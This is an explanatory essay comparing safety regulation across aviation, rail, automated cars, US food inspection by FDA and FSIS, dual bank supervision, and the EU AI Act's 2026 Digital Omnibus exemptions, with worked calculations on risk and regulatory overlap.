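Many deaths at once attract far more attention than the same number of scattered deaths. An estimated 17,175 people died on American roads in the first half of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. At about 95 deaths a day, road crashes killed as many people every sixteen hours as the PSA crash did. Within days of the PSA crash, the FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport. Federal investigators look into every civil aviation accident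 but only a few road crashes. Aviation also learns from close calls, while little information exists on them outside commercial aviation, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Statistics Annual Report 2025*. Regulators therefore have much better information about risks in aviation than on the roads.

Passengers' lack of control may also help explain why flying is regulated more strictly. People typically feel safer in vehicles they control, according to studies mentioned in Legally Sociable's *Large disparities in risk of death across American transportation modes* (2022). An airline passenger can do nothing about a worn part or a tired pilot, and so has good reason to want somebody to check both.

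Private flying helps to test these two explanations because the FAA regulates both it and the airlines. In 2024, 300 people died aboard general aviation aircraft, which are mostly private and business planes, and nobody died on a scheduled airline, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. Savage's figures for 2009 give 22.9 general aviation deaths per million hours flown. If two people were aboard on average, each ran a risk of about 11 in a million per hour. The risk of an hour in a car at 30 miles an hour was about 0.2 in a million, roughly one-fiftieth as high. The FAA certifies most small aircraft designs, but it demands much less of private pilots and their maintenance than of airlines. It is therefore strictest when the people on board are paying passengers who cannot judge the risk.

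Large crashes and helpless passengers seem to explain why governments watch operators closely, but not why the FAA approves the aircraft itself. A coach can carry fifty people who have no more control than airline passengers, and a crash can kill dozens of them. Coach companies need federal permission to operate, and their drivers need a special licence. Yet the coach's maker certifies its own product, just as a carmaker does.

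History may explain more of the difference. Airlines and aircraft makers wanted federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought the public would not fly without it, and Congress introduced it in 1926. Passengers frightened by a crash avoid all airlines, so careful companies gain from rules that restrain careless rivals. Car buyers, by contrast, tend to blame a crash on the driver. Congress did not require federal safety standards for cars until 1966, some seventy years after cars first went on sale.

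Sclair (2024), the publisher of General Aviation News, believes that without the FAA, insurers and investors would make manufacturers build nearly the same aircraft, and innovation would speed up dramatically. Boeing's 737 MAX is evidence against relying on commercial pressure in this way. Two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people and costing Boeing some $20 billion. Boeing had every commercial reason to prevent those crashes and did not. But the FAA had spent about five years certifying the aircraft, so the crashes are also evidence against relying on approval before sale.

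International standards explain why aviation rules are similar across countries, but not why they are strict. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) found that the American and European processes for approving airliners were largely similar, partly because of a 2008 agreement between the two sides. An airliner is hard to sell if foreign authorities will not accept its certificate, so a government that lowered its standard alone could hurt its own manufacturers. This pressure is weaker for cars because a manufacturer can build a different version for each market.

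The best explanation for cars is the number of people a rule would inconvenience. The National Safety Council counts 241 million licensed drivers and 298 million registered vehicles. To treat drivers as the FAA treats airline pilots, states would have to give them regular medical examinations and repeated tests. Drivers have resisted much milder demands. Under a NHTSA rule, most 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers were furious, and within about a year Congress forbade NHTSA to require such a device. The rule fits the part of Wilson's scheme where costs are spread over nearly everyone, except that here people noticed them. Pilots may dislike medical examinations, but they are a small group, and their passengers are glad of the examinations.

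Aviation's stricter rules do not necessarily cost more for each life they save. In the 1995 Harvard survey, the median cost per life-year saved was $78,000 for NHTSA, over three times the FAA's median.

### Train control

A single crash can sharply increase how much an industry has to spend on safety, as happened with railways. On September 12, 2008, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Five weeks later, a new law required positive train control, which stops a train automatically if the driver ignores a signal or goes too fast, on lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. Both chambers of Congress had already passed rail safety bills, so the crash hastened a law that was on its way, much as the elixir deaths did in 1938.

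The Federal Railroad Administration, another part of the Department of Transportation, had to write the rule. In 2010 it estimated the cost at $13.2 billion over twenty years and the safety benefits at $674 million, with future sums discounted at 3%. The Department then valued a statistical life at about $6 million. Even if the whole benefit had consisted of prevented deaths, the cost would have been:

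*$13.2 billion ÷ ($674 million ÷ $6 million) ≈ $118 million per death prevented*

The real figure was higher, because the benefits also included preventing injuries and damage. The estimate left out disputed savings from running trains closer together. The Department probably would not have chosen a rule that cost about twenty times its benefits, but Congress required it.

The rule also focused on the smallest group of victims. By Savage's count, 70 passengers died on American commuter and Amtrak trains between 2000 and 2009, 24 of them in 2008. In the same decade, trains killed about 4,800 trespassers and nearly 3,500 people at level crossings. They died one or two at a time, and the public tends to blame them for their deaths.

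Britain faced the same decision and chose differently. After a collision at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended a similar system for the national network. The railway later estimated that it would cost about £14 million per life saved, many times what the government would spend to save a life on the roads, and ministers chose a cheaper system instead. In 1999, before the cheaper system was in place, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and 31 people died. The more expensive system would probably have stopped that train. The calculation may still have been right, since the money might have saved more people elsewhere, but few ministers would want to defend it after a crash.

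### Does strictness keep out safer machines?

Roslyn Layton argues that American policy has its priorities backwards, because the country tolerates more than 100 road deaths a day while unions and sector regulators hold back automation in railways and air traffic control that could make travel safer. Driverless freight trains already run in Australia. There is a similar dispute over electric air taxis. Some people want the safety target to be one catastrophic failure in 100 million flight hours instead of one in a billion. The Air Current reports that they point to cases where the stricter target kept safety equipment from spreading, while its supporters reply that anything less would be cutting corners.

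Aircraft software is also strictly regulated. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* explains that flight-critical software must meet the most demanding of five levels, and that this would apply to software that flies the aircraft by itself. At that level, engineers have to trace the code back to written requirements, which is very hard for a neural network because it learns its behaviour from examples.

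The argument is stronger for aviation than for trains. Sixteen American railway employees died on duty in 2009, so removing the crew would save few lives directly, and a driverless freight train cannot stop for a car on the line any faster than a crewed one. Automation would save more lives indirectly if cheaper rail freight took trucks off the road, since crashes involving large trucks killed 3,380 people that year. Strict rules can also lead to automation, as they did with positive train control.

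Aviation regulators would do better to require less proof for equipment that can only help. The FAA did this in 2014, when it simplified approval for instruments that warn private pilots of an approaching stall. It also considered the risks of driving in 2005, when it decided not to make parents buy separate seats for children under two. It reasoned that the extra fare would lead some families to drive instead, and that more people would die as a result.

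### Automated cars

Several of the reasons for regulating cars less strictly than planes don't apply to self-driving cars. The people inside have no control, a few companies operate the fleets, and there is no driver who would have to take a medical examination. Passengers and officials also react to a single crash much as they do in aviation. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open about the accident, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had stopped funding the service.

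Federal rules for self-driving cars have nevertheless stayed close to those for ordinary cars. Every state makes new drivers pass a test, but no federal standard requires a test of the driving software. A car that meets existing standards needs no federal permission to drive itself, although some states, including California, require permits. Since 2021 NHTSA has made companies report crashes that involve automated driving. In June 2025 it gave them more time to report and exempted some less serious crashes.

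Some of the standards assume a human driver, so they are harder to apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. A maker can apply for an exemption, usually limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, and in 2025 NHTSA promised quicker decisions. NHTSA (2020) had already confirmed that a maker may certify a car even if the agency cannot carry out its own test procedures on it. Self-certification is meant to rely on the government checking cars afterwards, which it may be unable to do for these vehicles.

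Legal scholars disagree about whether to copy aviation. Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney, cited in *Steering Towards Safety*, argue that the opportunities lost under a more intrusive system would outweigh its benefits. Spencer Mathews wants type approval on the FAA's model, which he says permits innovation while protecting the public.

Approval would have to rely on something other than a record of deaths. In the first half of 2026, American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles. If automated cars were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of their driving *N* miles without a death would be:

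*probability = e^(−1.02 × N ÷ 100 million)*

Cars with an average death rate would have a 5% chance of driving about 294 million miles without a death, so a company would need that many miles without one to be reasonably sure that its cars are safer than average. Waymo, the largest American operator, had reached 100 million miles by July 2025. A regulator that wanted proof before the first sale would have to use tests, simulation and data on less serious crashes, as the FAA does when it certifies an aircraft that has never carried a passenger.

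Human drivers would kill about one person over 100 million miles. If automated cars would cover that distance in a year, delaying them by a year would lead to about one extra death, even if the cars were perfect. At 100 billion miles a year, about 3% of American driving, the delay would lead to about a thousand. The case for careful approval is therefore strongest now, while the fleets are small, and it weakens as they grow if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

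Congress has considered a middle course. The bipartisan SELF DRIVE Act would make companies submit a "safety case", which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Upstream's *The SELF DRIVE Act Returns*, a blog post from a vehicle-security firm, traces the idea to the FAA's certification process. The bill's process would only slightly resemble the FAA's unless NHTSA could reject the argument and keep the car off the road.

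Britain has gone further with its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the Act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxis from spring 2026.

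## Does dividing a hazard among several regulators weaken protection?

The FAA oversees nearly all of aviation safety, whereas GAO counted 16 federal agencies with some part in food safety. Most of the food safety work falls to FDA and the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the Department of Agriculture that covers meat, poultry and processed eggs.

The split in food regulation goes back to 1906, when Congress passed two laws on the same day. The meat law put government inspectors inside slaughterhouses, while the food and drug law let the government prosecute companies that had already sold bad food. The Department of Agriculture enforced both until 1940, when the FDA left it.

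### Daily visits and five-year visits

FSIS still follows the 1906 pattern. Its inspectors examine every carcass, and every working day they visit plants that process meat but don't slaughter animals. A 2011 law requires FDA to inspect an American food factory once every three years if it rates the factory high-risk, and once every five years otherwise. Over three years, an inspector therefore visits a sausage maker about 750 times and a high-risk cheese maker once. An FSIS inspector may spend only an hour or two at a processing plant, while an FDA inspection takes one to four days, but the sausage maker still gets far more inspection time.

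FDA has not kept even to this schedule. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* shows that it missed its domestic targets every year from 2018 to 2023. In 2021, during the pandemic, it missed 49% of the high-risk factories due for inspection and 74% of the others. Nearly a third of the inspections it counted towards its targets were only attempts, for example at factories that turned out to have closed. Abroad, FDA averaged 917 inspections a year against a target of 19,200, which its officials called unrealistic.

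Meeting the domestic schedule would not be very expensive. FDA has about 17,000 high-risk factories on its list and 58,000 others, and an inspection costs it about $28,600 at the first group and $14,900 at the second:

*(17,000 ÷ 3) × $28,600 + (58,000 ÷ 5) × $14,900 ≈ $335 million a year*

States carry out about half of the inspections at food processing plants under contract, according to Agri-Pulse, so the actual cost may be lower. FSIS spent $1.24 billion in 2025, according to USAFacts, and Henderson (2025) reported that a Senate committee's bill for 2026 would support nearly 8,000 frontline inspection staff. In the early 2020s, FDA's food programme had about as much money as FSIS, a little over $1 billion a year, but covered several times as much food.

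The illness figures make the division of money look odd. In *Attribution of Foodborne Illnesses, Hospitalizations, and Deaths to Food Commodities* (2013), John Painter and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention traced outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 to types of food. The table shows their estimates alongside the two agencies' duties. It assigns all meat and poultry to FSIS and everything else to FDA, which is slightly wrong for eggs and a few other foods.

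| | FSIS | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the food supply | about 20% | nearly 80% |
| Visits to a processing plant | every working day | every three or five years |
| Yearly spending on food | about $1.2 billion | a little over $1 billion |
| Share of foodborne illness | 22% | 78% |
| Share of deaths from it | 29% | 71% |

For each illness, the government spends about three and a half times as much on FSIS's foods as on FDA's, and for each death about two and a half times as much. This does not prove that the money is in the wrong place, because meat might cause far more illness if inspectors visited less often. To judge that, we would need to know how much illness the next million dollars would prevent at each agency, which nobody seems to have measured. But the difference comes from two statutes, not from a comparison of risks. Under them, one factory gets daily visits while its neighbour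 gets one every five years. Someone designing a system today would probably try something in between first.

Frequent inspection can also fail to prevent harm. In 2024 Boar's Head deli meat caused an outbreak of *Listeria*, a bacterium especially dangerous to pregnant women and old people. By late November the outbreak had made at least 61 people ill and killed ten, according to GAO. The meat came from a Virginia plant where inspectors had been present every working day and had recorded 69 violations in a year, including mould and insects. The inspectors were state employees working under an agreement with FSIS, so the state wrote the reports but FSIS had the power to close the plant. Two years later FSIS was still changing its controls, and *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) describes one of the changes.

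### Pizza, sandwiches and catfish

Products on the boundary between the agencies give the clearest comparison, because nearly identical foods fall under different regulators. FDA regulates frozen cheese pizza, and FSIS regulates frozen pizza with meat. The Item explains that government inspectors check a pepperoni pizza at the slaughterhouse, the pepperoni factory and the pizza factory. The factory that makes the cheese pizza may go five years without a visit. A packaged ham sandwich falls under FSIS if it has one slice of bread and under FDA if it has two.

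The meat justifies some of the difference, since pepperoni can carry bacteria that cheese usually does not, but it does not justify all of it. Cheese has caused fatal *Listeria* outbreaks, including one in 2024 that put 23 people in hospital and killed two, and the ham in a closed sandwich is no safer than the ham in an open one. Some factories make products regulated by each agency, and an FSIS inspector who is there every day has no duty to check the cheese line. A 2002 law allowed FDA to commission other agencies' staff to do such inspections, but GAO found a few years later that FDA and the Department of Agriculture had not used it.

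The case of catfish shows that an industry may want a stricter regulator. American catfish farmers were losing sales to Vietnamese fish, and in 2008 Congress moved catfish from FDA to the Department of Agriculture, which requires foreign countries to show that their inspection is equivalent to its own. All other fish stayed with FDA, and GAO objected that this would duplicate work and split the oversight of seafood. The change probably gave buyers of catfish more protection, though there was little evidence that catfish needed it more than other fish did.

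Some hazards cross from one agency's jurisdiction into the other's. In 2018, romaine lettuce from Arizona made about 200 people ill with *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that lives harmlessly in cattle but can cause kidney failure in children. FDA found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal beside a feedlot holding more than 100,000 cattle, but could not establish how the bacteria got there. FDA regulates the lettuce and FSIS regulates the cattle once they reach the slaughterhouse, but neither regulates the bacteria on a feedlot.

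A similar gap exists for chickens, which pick up *Salmonella* on the farm, where FSIS has no authority. FDA requires most large egg farms to control *Salmonella* in their hens, but no federal agency requires this of farms that raise chickens for meat. The work is split even within the Department of Agriculture, and in January 2025 GAO recommended that FSIS and the department's animal-health agency renew their agreement on reducing disease-causing bacteria. GAO has long blamed fragmentation for inconsistent oversight and wasted resources. It called for a national food safety strategy in 2017, but as of January 2025 the White House budget office had no plans for one. Several other countries have merged their food agencies.

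### Why ground beef and chicken have different rules

Since 1994, it has been illegal to sell raw ground beef containing any *E. coli* O157:H7, but companies may sell most raw chicken with *Salmonella* in it. FSIS regulates both, so the division of food regulation between FSIS and FDA does not explain this difference. The explanation begins with an assumption about cooking.

American law forbids the sale of "adulterated" meat and poultry. Food containing an added substance is adulterated if the substance *may* make it harmful, but food containing a naturally occurring substance is adulterated only if the amount present would *ordinarily* make it harmful. For most of the twentieth century, officials and courts thought that bacteria in raw meat did not ordinarily make it harmful, because people cook meat before eating it. In 1974 a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning for *Salmonella*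 in a case brought by public health groups that wanted warning labels.

The assumption that ordinary cooking kills the bacteria did not hold for burgers. Bacteria on a steak stay on the surface, where the pan kills them, but grinding spreads them through the meat, and many Americans eat burgers pink in the middle. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain made more than 700 people ill, and four children died. The next year Michael Taylor, the head of the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), told a meat industry convention that the agency would treat ground beef containing the strain responsible, E. coli O157:H7, as adulterated. Supermarket and meat industry groups sued and lost. The judge accepted that cooking burgers rare was an ordinary way to cook them. FSIS extended the ban in 1999 to cuts that companies would later grind or tenderise, and in 2011 to six related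 strains. Between 2000 and 2004 the share of ground beef samples that tested positive fell by about 80%, and most of the fall came after FSIS ordered plants in 2002 to reassess their controls.

No *Salmonella* outbreak had the effect that the Jack in the Box outbreak had for *E. coli*. An estimated 125,000 Americans a year catch *Salmonella* from chicken and 43,000 from turkey, according to NTD's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Rule to Limit Salmonella in Raw Poultry* (2025), but they fall ill a few at a time, and most never learn which meal made them sick. FSIS set performance standards, which limit the share of a plant's samples that may test positive. In 2001 an appeals court ruled that the agency could not shut down a Texas beef grinder for failing them. The court reasoned that the *Salmonella* might already have been in the meat the grinder bought, and it still thought that cooking dealt with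 the hazard.

Law, public alarm and the difficulty of tracing harm all favor the same outcome here, so this case cannot show how much each one mattered. The law alone does not explain the outcome, however, because FSIS created the *E. coli* ban by reinterpreting an old statute, without a new act of Congress, and could have tried the same with *Salmonella* much earlier than it did.

### The Salmonella proposals of 2024

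FSIS eventually tried to limit *Salmonella* in a product that people could not be assumed to cook thoroughly. Raw chicken breasts stuffed with cheese or ham come breaded and browned, so they look cooked, and people often heat them too little even when the label says they are raw. FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024) declared them adulterated if they contained at least one colony-forming unit, roughly one live bacterium, of *Salmonella* per gram.

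Poultry companies argued that *Salmonella* occurs naturally in chickens, so the harder "ordinarily" test applied. FSIS replied that the bacteria live in the skin, bones and feather follicles, and that cutting and grinding spread them into the meat. It relied on a 1980 case about mercury in swordfish, in which a court held that if pollution had put some of the mercury in the fish, all of it legally counted as added. FSIS also believed the product met the harder test, because people ordinarily undercook it.

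In August 2024 FSIS proposed barring companies from selling raw chicken and ground turkey with more than 10 units of *Salmonella* per gram or any detectable amount of the most virulent types, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. By January 2025 the agency had received 7,089 comments, most from organised letter-writing campaigns. It dropped the plan three months into the new administration. FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025) lists the issues that drew the most comment, including the agency's legal authority, the choice of limits and the burden on small producers, but does not identify which were decisive.

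The rule for stuffed chicken is still in place, but FSIS postponed the tests that would enforce it from May to November 2025, and then indefinitely. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) explains that the planned method was inaccurate near the limit. A sample with 0.9 units per gram had a 75% chance of testing at 1 or more, and a sample with 0.5 units had a 40% chance. FSIS had always tested only for whether a germ was present, as it does with *E. coli* in beef, and had never had to enforce a numerical limit.

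The test's real problems do not justify having no tests. Chicken with 0.9 units per gram is almost as contaminated as chicken with 1, so many of these errors would penalise companies that were barely inside the limit. FSIS could act only on results well above the limit, which would let some bad batches through but still catch the worst. Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026) says that in 2024 the agency named a commercial test it described as validated at this level. Officials said they had since found inaccuracies in it but had not released the data. FSIS answered that it was reviewing the datasets, according to OFW Law's *June Food and Agriculture Regulatory Recap* (2026).

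RFD-TV's *USDA lays out a five-point plan towards food safety standards* reports that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins had meanwhile told FSIS to find a new "practical approach" to *Salmonella*. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS Announces Pilot Program to Evaluate Salmonella Control Strategies* (2026) describes the main result so far, a voluntary pilot. Plants that measure *Salmonella* at several points in production, or adopt a proven control step, can have their record judged over as little as 13 weeks instead of 52 and may ask to take fewer routine samples. Bill Marler, a lawyer who has represented many victims of food poisoning, complained, "This one measures. It does not decide." The data could support a better rule later, but until there is one, protection remains as it was before 2024.

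FDA could not step in when FSIS withdrew, because it has no authority over raw chicken at the plant, and federal law largely stops states from setting stricter rules. For this hazard, the United States already has a single responsible regulator, as critics of fragmentation recommend, and a policy change at that regulator was enough to end the plan.

### When a second regulator helps

Whether another regulator would have helped depends on how the two share the work. They can divide the field, as FDA and FSIS mostly do, so that each is responsible for its own part. Their responsibilities can also overlap, so that both cover the same hazard and either can stop it.

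Suppose that a regulator misses 20% of the hazards it is responsible for. If two such regulators divide the field between them, they still miss 20%, plus whatever falls in the gaps. If nobody is responsible for 5% of the hazards, the total is:

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 24%*

Now let both cover everything. If their mistakes are independent, a hazard escapes only when both miss it:

*0.20 × 0.20 = 4%*

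The political scientist Martin Landau made this case for overlap in 1969, by analogy with the spare systems in an aircraft. But a spare engine does not work less hard because another engine is running, and an inspector might. A lone inspector who catches a hazard has always made a difference. An inspector whose colleague already catches 80% of hazards makes a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases, so the same effort achieves a fifth as much. If both respond by relaxing until each misses half:

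*0.50 × 0.50 = 25%*

Two regulators can protect people less well than one if sharing a hazard makes each less careful. If one regulator working alone misses 20% of hazards, two regulators whose misses are independent do better together as long as each misses less than about 45%, the square root of 0.20. Each one's catch rate could therefore fall from 80% to about 55% before overlap weakened protection.

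The assumption that regulators make independent mistakes is more doubtful, because two agencies may rely on the same company's test results or share the same mistaken theory. Suppose each regulator misses 20% of hazards, and half of those misses come from a common cause, so that both miss the same 10% of hazards and make independent mistakes on the rest. Each then misses about 11% of the remaining 90%, and the pair misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11², or about 11% of all hazards. That is better than 20% but nearly three times the 4% expected if all their mistakes were independent.

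Protection also depends on who can stop the product. If the two agencies have to agree before either can act, they stop only the hazards that both catch, which is 64% (0.80 × 0.80), and the other 36% get through. Something like this can happen when the law requires one agency to take account of another, as in the disputes over EPA's and OSHA's roles in regulating asbestos and methylene chloride.

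Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled a firm that may bribe or otherwise win over the officials who know its secrets. An official who knows everything about the firm can hide everything, so the firm has much to gain by winning that official over. If two officials each know only part, neither can hide everything, and the government can prevent corruption more cheaply, provided the officials do not collude with each other.

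*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to make and may disagree with the politicians who appoint them. Giving several agencies the same task helps most when none of them shares the politicians' aims, because several reluctant agencies are more likely to get something done than one. It helps much less when one agency already shares those aims, because the others then leave the work to it. In this model, as in the 25% example, several agencies can achieve less than one would alone.

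In both models, firms can't choose their regulator, but in practice some can. Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, changed its legal form in 2007, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. Food companies have less choice, although one can still change which agency regulates its ham sandwich by using two slices of bread instead of one.

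### Banks with two supervisors

Food regulation offers no good experiment, because no factory switches between FDA and FSIS at random, but banking offers something close to one. A state-chartered bank has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. For many of these banks, the state and federal supervisors take turns conducting the full examination. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used this rotation as an experiment in *Inconsistent Regulators*.

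Both supervisors use the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one close to failure. A poor rating raises the price of a bank's deposit insurance and can limit what the bank may do. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank cannot arrange for the gentler examiner to come in a bad year. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank without worrying that weak banks end up with one supervisor and strong banks with the other.

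Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also changed their behaviour as supervision rotated between the two, reporting more bad loans, lower profits and more capital to absorb losses under federal examiners. In states where the gap between the two supervisors was wider, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government's emergency aid after the crisis.

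State supervisors were more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy, which a strict rating might hurt by reducing lending, and because some had fewer resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the capture-theory explanation that state examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at the banks.

This is the best-measured evidence on divided supervision, and it supports two of the theories. State and federal supervisors used the same rulebook, but the state was persistently more lenient, as people who fear a race to the bottom would expect. However, federal examiners returned regularly, and a bank that only the state examined would never have had the federal downgrade. Alternation therefore probably protected depositors better than state supervision alone, though it may have protected them less well than federal supervision alone. The study could not test either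 comparison directly, because every bank in it had both supervisors. Bank failures are also a different kind of harm from food poisoning.

### The cost to firms

Companies commonly complain that several regulators cost more than one, and here there is evidence from across the economy. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics. They measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies, and then how much of each listed company's annual report dealt with it:

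*a firm's fragmentation = sum over topics of (share of its report on the topic × spread of the topic across agencies)*

For example, if a company gave 60% of its report to a topic with a spread of 0.8 and 40% to one with a spread of 0.2, its score would be 0.56. A company's score can change from year to year, so they could compare the company with itself in other years as well as with others in its industry.

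Fragmented regulation could raise firms' profits if they can lobby the friendliest agency and follow its rules, or lower them if agencies duplicate or contradict one another. One study found that companies with more fragmented regulation had higher overheads, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth, and that fewer new firms entered their industries. This held after allowing for the amount of regulation, measured by the number of words on each topic. The result is evidence against the idea that firms as a whole gain from having several regulators to choose from, though a few may, as Countrywide did for a while.

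The damage was much smaller where agencies had written documents jointly. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that contradictory demands cost firms more than duplicated ones. If so, agencies could remove much of the expense of overlap by agreeing on their requirements while keeping two sets of inspectors.

The index does not measure safety. Most of the Federal Register is unrelated to safety, and the outcomes are all financial. A food company's overheads might rise because two agencies together catch more contamination, or because they require the same records in two formats, and the company's score would be the same in either case.

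## Which industries won exemptions from the EU's AI Act, and why?

The European Union also heard complaints that two sets of rules cost more than one, and it reopened its AI Act in 2026, before the strictest parts had taken effect. The Act, which dates from 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its heaviest other requirements on high-risk systems. Their makers must manage risks, choose suitable training data, document the system, log its operation, make human oversight possible and keep the system accurate and secure. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, such as hiring, education and policing. Annex I covers AI inside regulated products, such as machines and medical scanners. This AI is high-risk if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and if the product's own law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

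### Section A and Section B

How much of the Act applies to an industry depends on which section of Annex I covers it. Section A originally listed twelve product laws, including those on machinery, toys, medical devices and radio equipment. High-risk AI in these products must meet both the Act's requirements and the product's own law. Section B covers aircraft, cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains and ships' equipment. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to AI in these products, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for those industries.

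Section B was therefore a partial exemption from the start. It sets no deadline, and a duty to take a requirement into account is weaker than a duty to adopt it. Two years after the Act became law, the EU still said the transfer would happen "in due course".

DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group for technology companies, also used Section B to argue for further exemptions, and wanted to move every Section A product into it. Its *Q&A* (2026) argues that nobody claims AI in cars or aircraft has escaped the Act's approach, so the same arrangement should work for machines and medical devices. But cars and aircraft need official approval before sale, while the makers of many Section A products can certify the products themselves. The arrangement was also untested, since the Act's requirements had not yet been added to the rules for most Section B products.

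### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The table sorts the changes that loosened the Act by how they weakened it.

| Change | Route | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery moves to Section B | Narrower scope | The high-risk requirements no longer apply directly |
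| New definition of "safety component" | Narrower scope | AI used only for convenience or efficiency drops out, unless its failure endangers people |
| Products that need outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference | Narrower scope | AI inside them is no longer high-risk under Annex I |
| Equivalence test for Section A products | Narrower scope, if the Commission uses it | A requirement can give way to a sector law that protects as well |
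| High-risk deadlines | Delay | Annex III uses move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Delay | Systems already on sale have until 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Lower level | Companies must support it but no longer have to ensure it |
| Paperwork for smaller companies | Lower level | More of them may use simplified documents and quality systems |
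| Registration of systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk | Lower level | Makers still register, with fewer details |
| Fines for companies just above the small-business limit | Weaker enforcement | The maximum is lower |

Other changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI that creates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material showing child abuse, unless the maker has built in adequate safeguards. Companies that supply AI for someone else's high-risk system can now be fined for withholding information the system's maker needs. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to inspect and fine companies, but these powers do not cover AI in Annex I products.

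Late standards were a real reason for the delay. Companies can show they comply by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has officially recognised. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

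But a delay can also become a permanent exemption. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hospital scanner first sold in July 2028 would qualify, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

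The new definition of "safety component" changed less than either side had expected. AI now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks, but lawmakers kept the part of the 2024 definition that also covers any component whose failure endangers people. Software that sets a robot arm's speed to save time, for example, is still a safety component if a malfunction could make the arm hit somebody, even if its maker calls this optimisation. The narrowing may matter more for damage to property, because the clause on dangerous failures mentions only health and safety.

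VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, had wanted more, proposing that a component should not count as having a safety function if the product cannot work without it. A driverless forklift cannot work without the AI that steers it around people, so its maker could have argued that this AI had no safety function.

Lawmakers also dropped at least one proposal to weaken the rules. BSI (2026), a British certifier, complained that a draft would stop certifiers from examining the data used to train and test AI in Section A products. The final regulation keeps those checks.

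### How machinery's exemption works

After its move to Section B, machinery is still treated differently from cars, because the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law by a fixed date. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Medical devices and toys | Cars and aircraft | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of Annex I | A | B, since 2024 | B, since 2026 |
| How the requirements reach the product | Directly from the Act | The Commission takes them into account in sector rules | The Commission must write them into machinery law |
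| Protection the sector rules must give | The Act applies itself | Not specified | "Consistent" with the Act |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None | 2 August 2028 |
| If the Commission does nothing | The requirements apply anyway | Sector rules stay as they are | Machinery law stays as it is |

The machinery change in the last row is the most important because it changes what happens when the regulator does nothing. The 1962 American drug law did the same in the opposite direction. Before the Omnibus, the AI requirements would have applied to machines even if the Commission did nothing. Now they will not apply until the Commission adds them through a delegated act, a regulation that it writes under a power given to it by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can veto the act within two months, or four if they extend the period, and a veto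 would also leave machinery without the AI requirements.

The final wording is better for workers than the Parliament's proposal. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Parliament wanted to stop the Commission from going beyond the AI Act's requirements when writing them into sector law. The regulation instead requires protection consistent with the Act and contains no such limit.

### An emergency brake on a forklift

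*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift with an AI system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, and the system fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the software was to blame.

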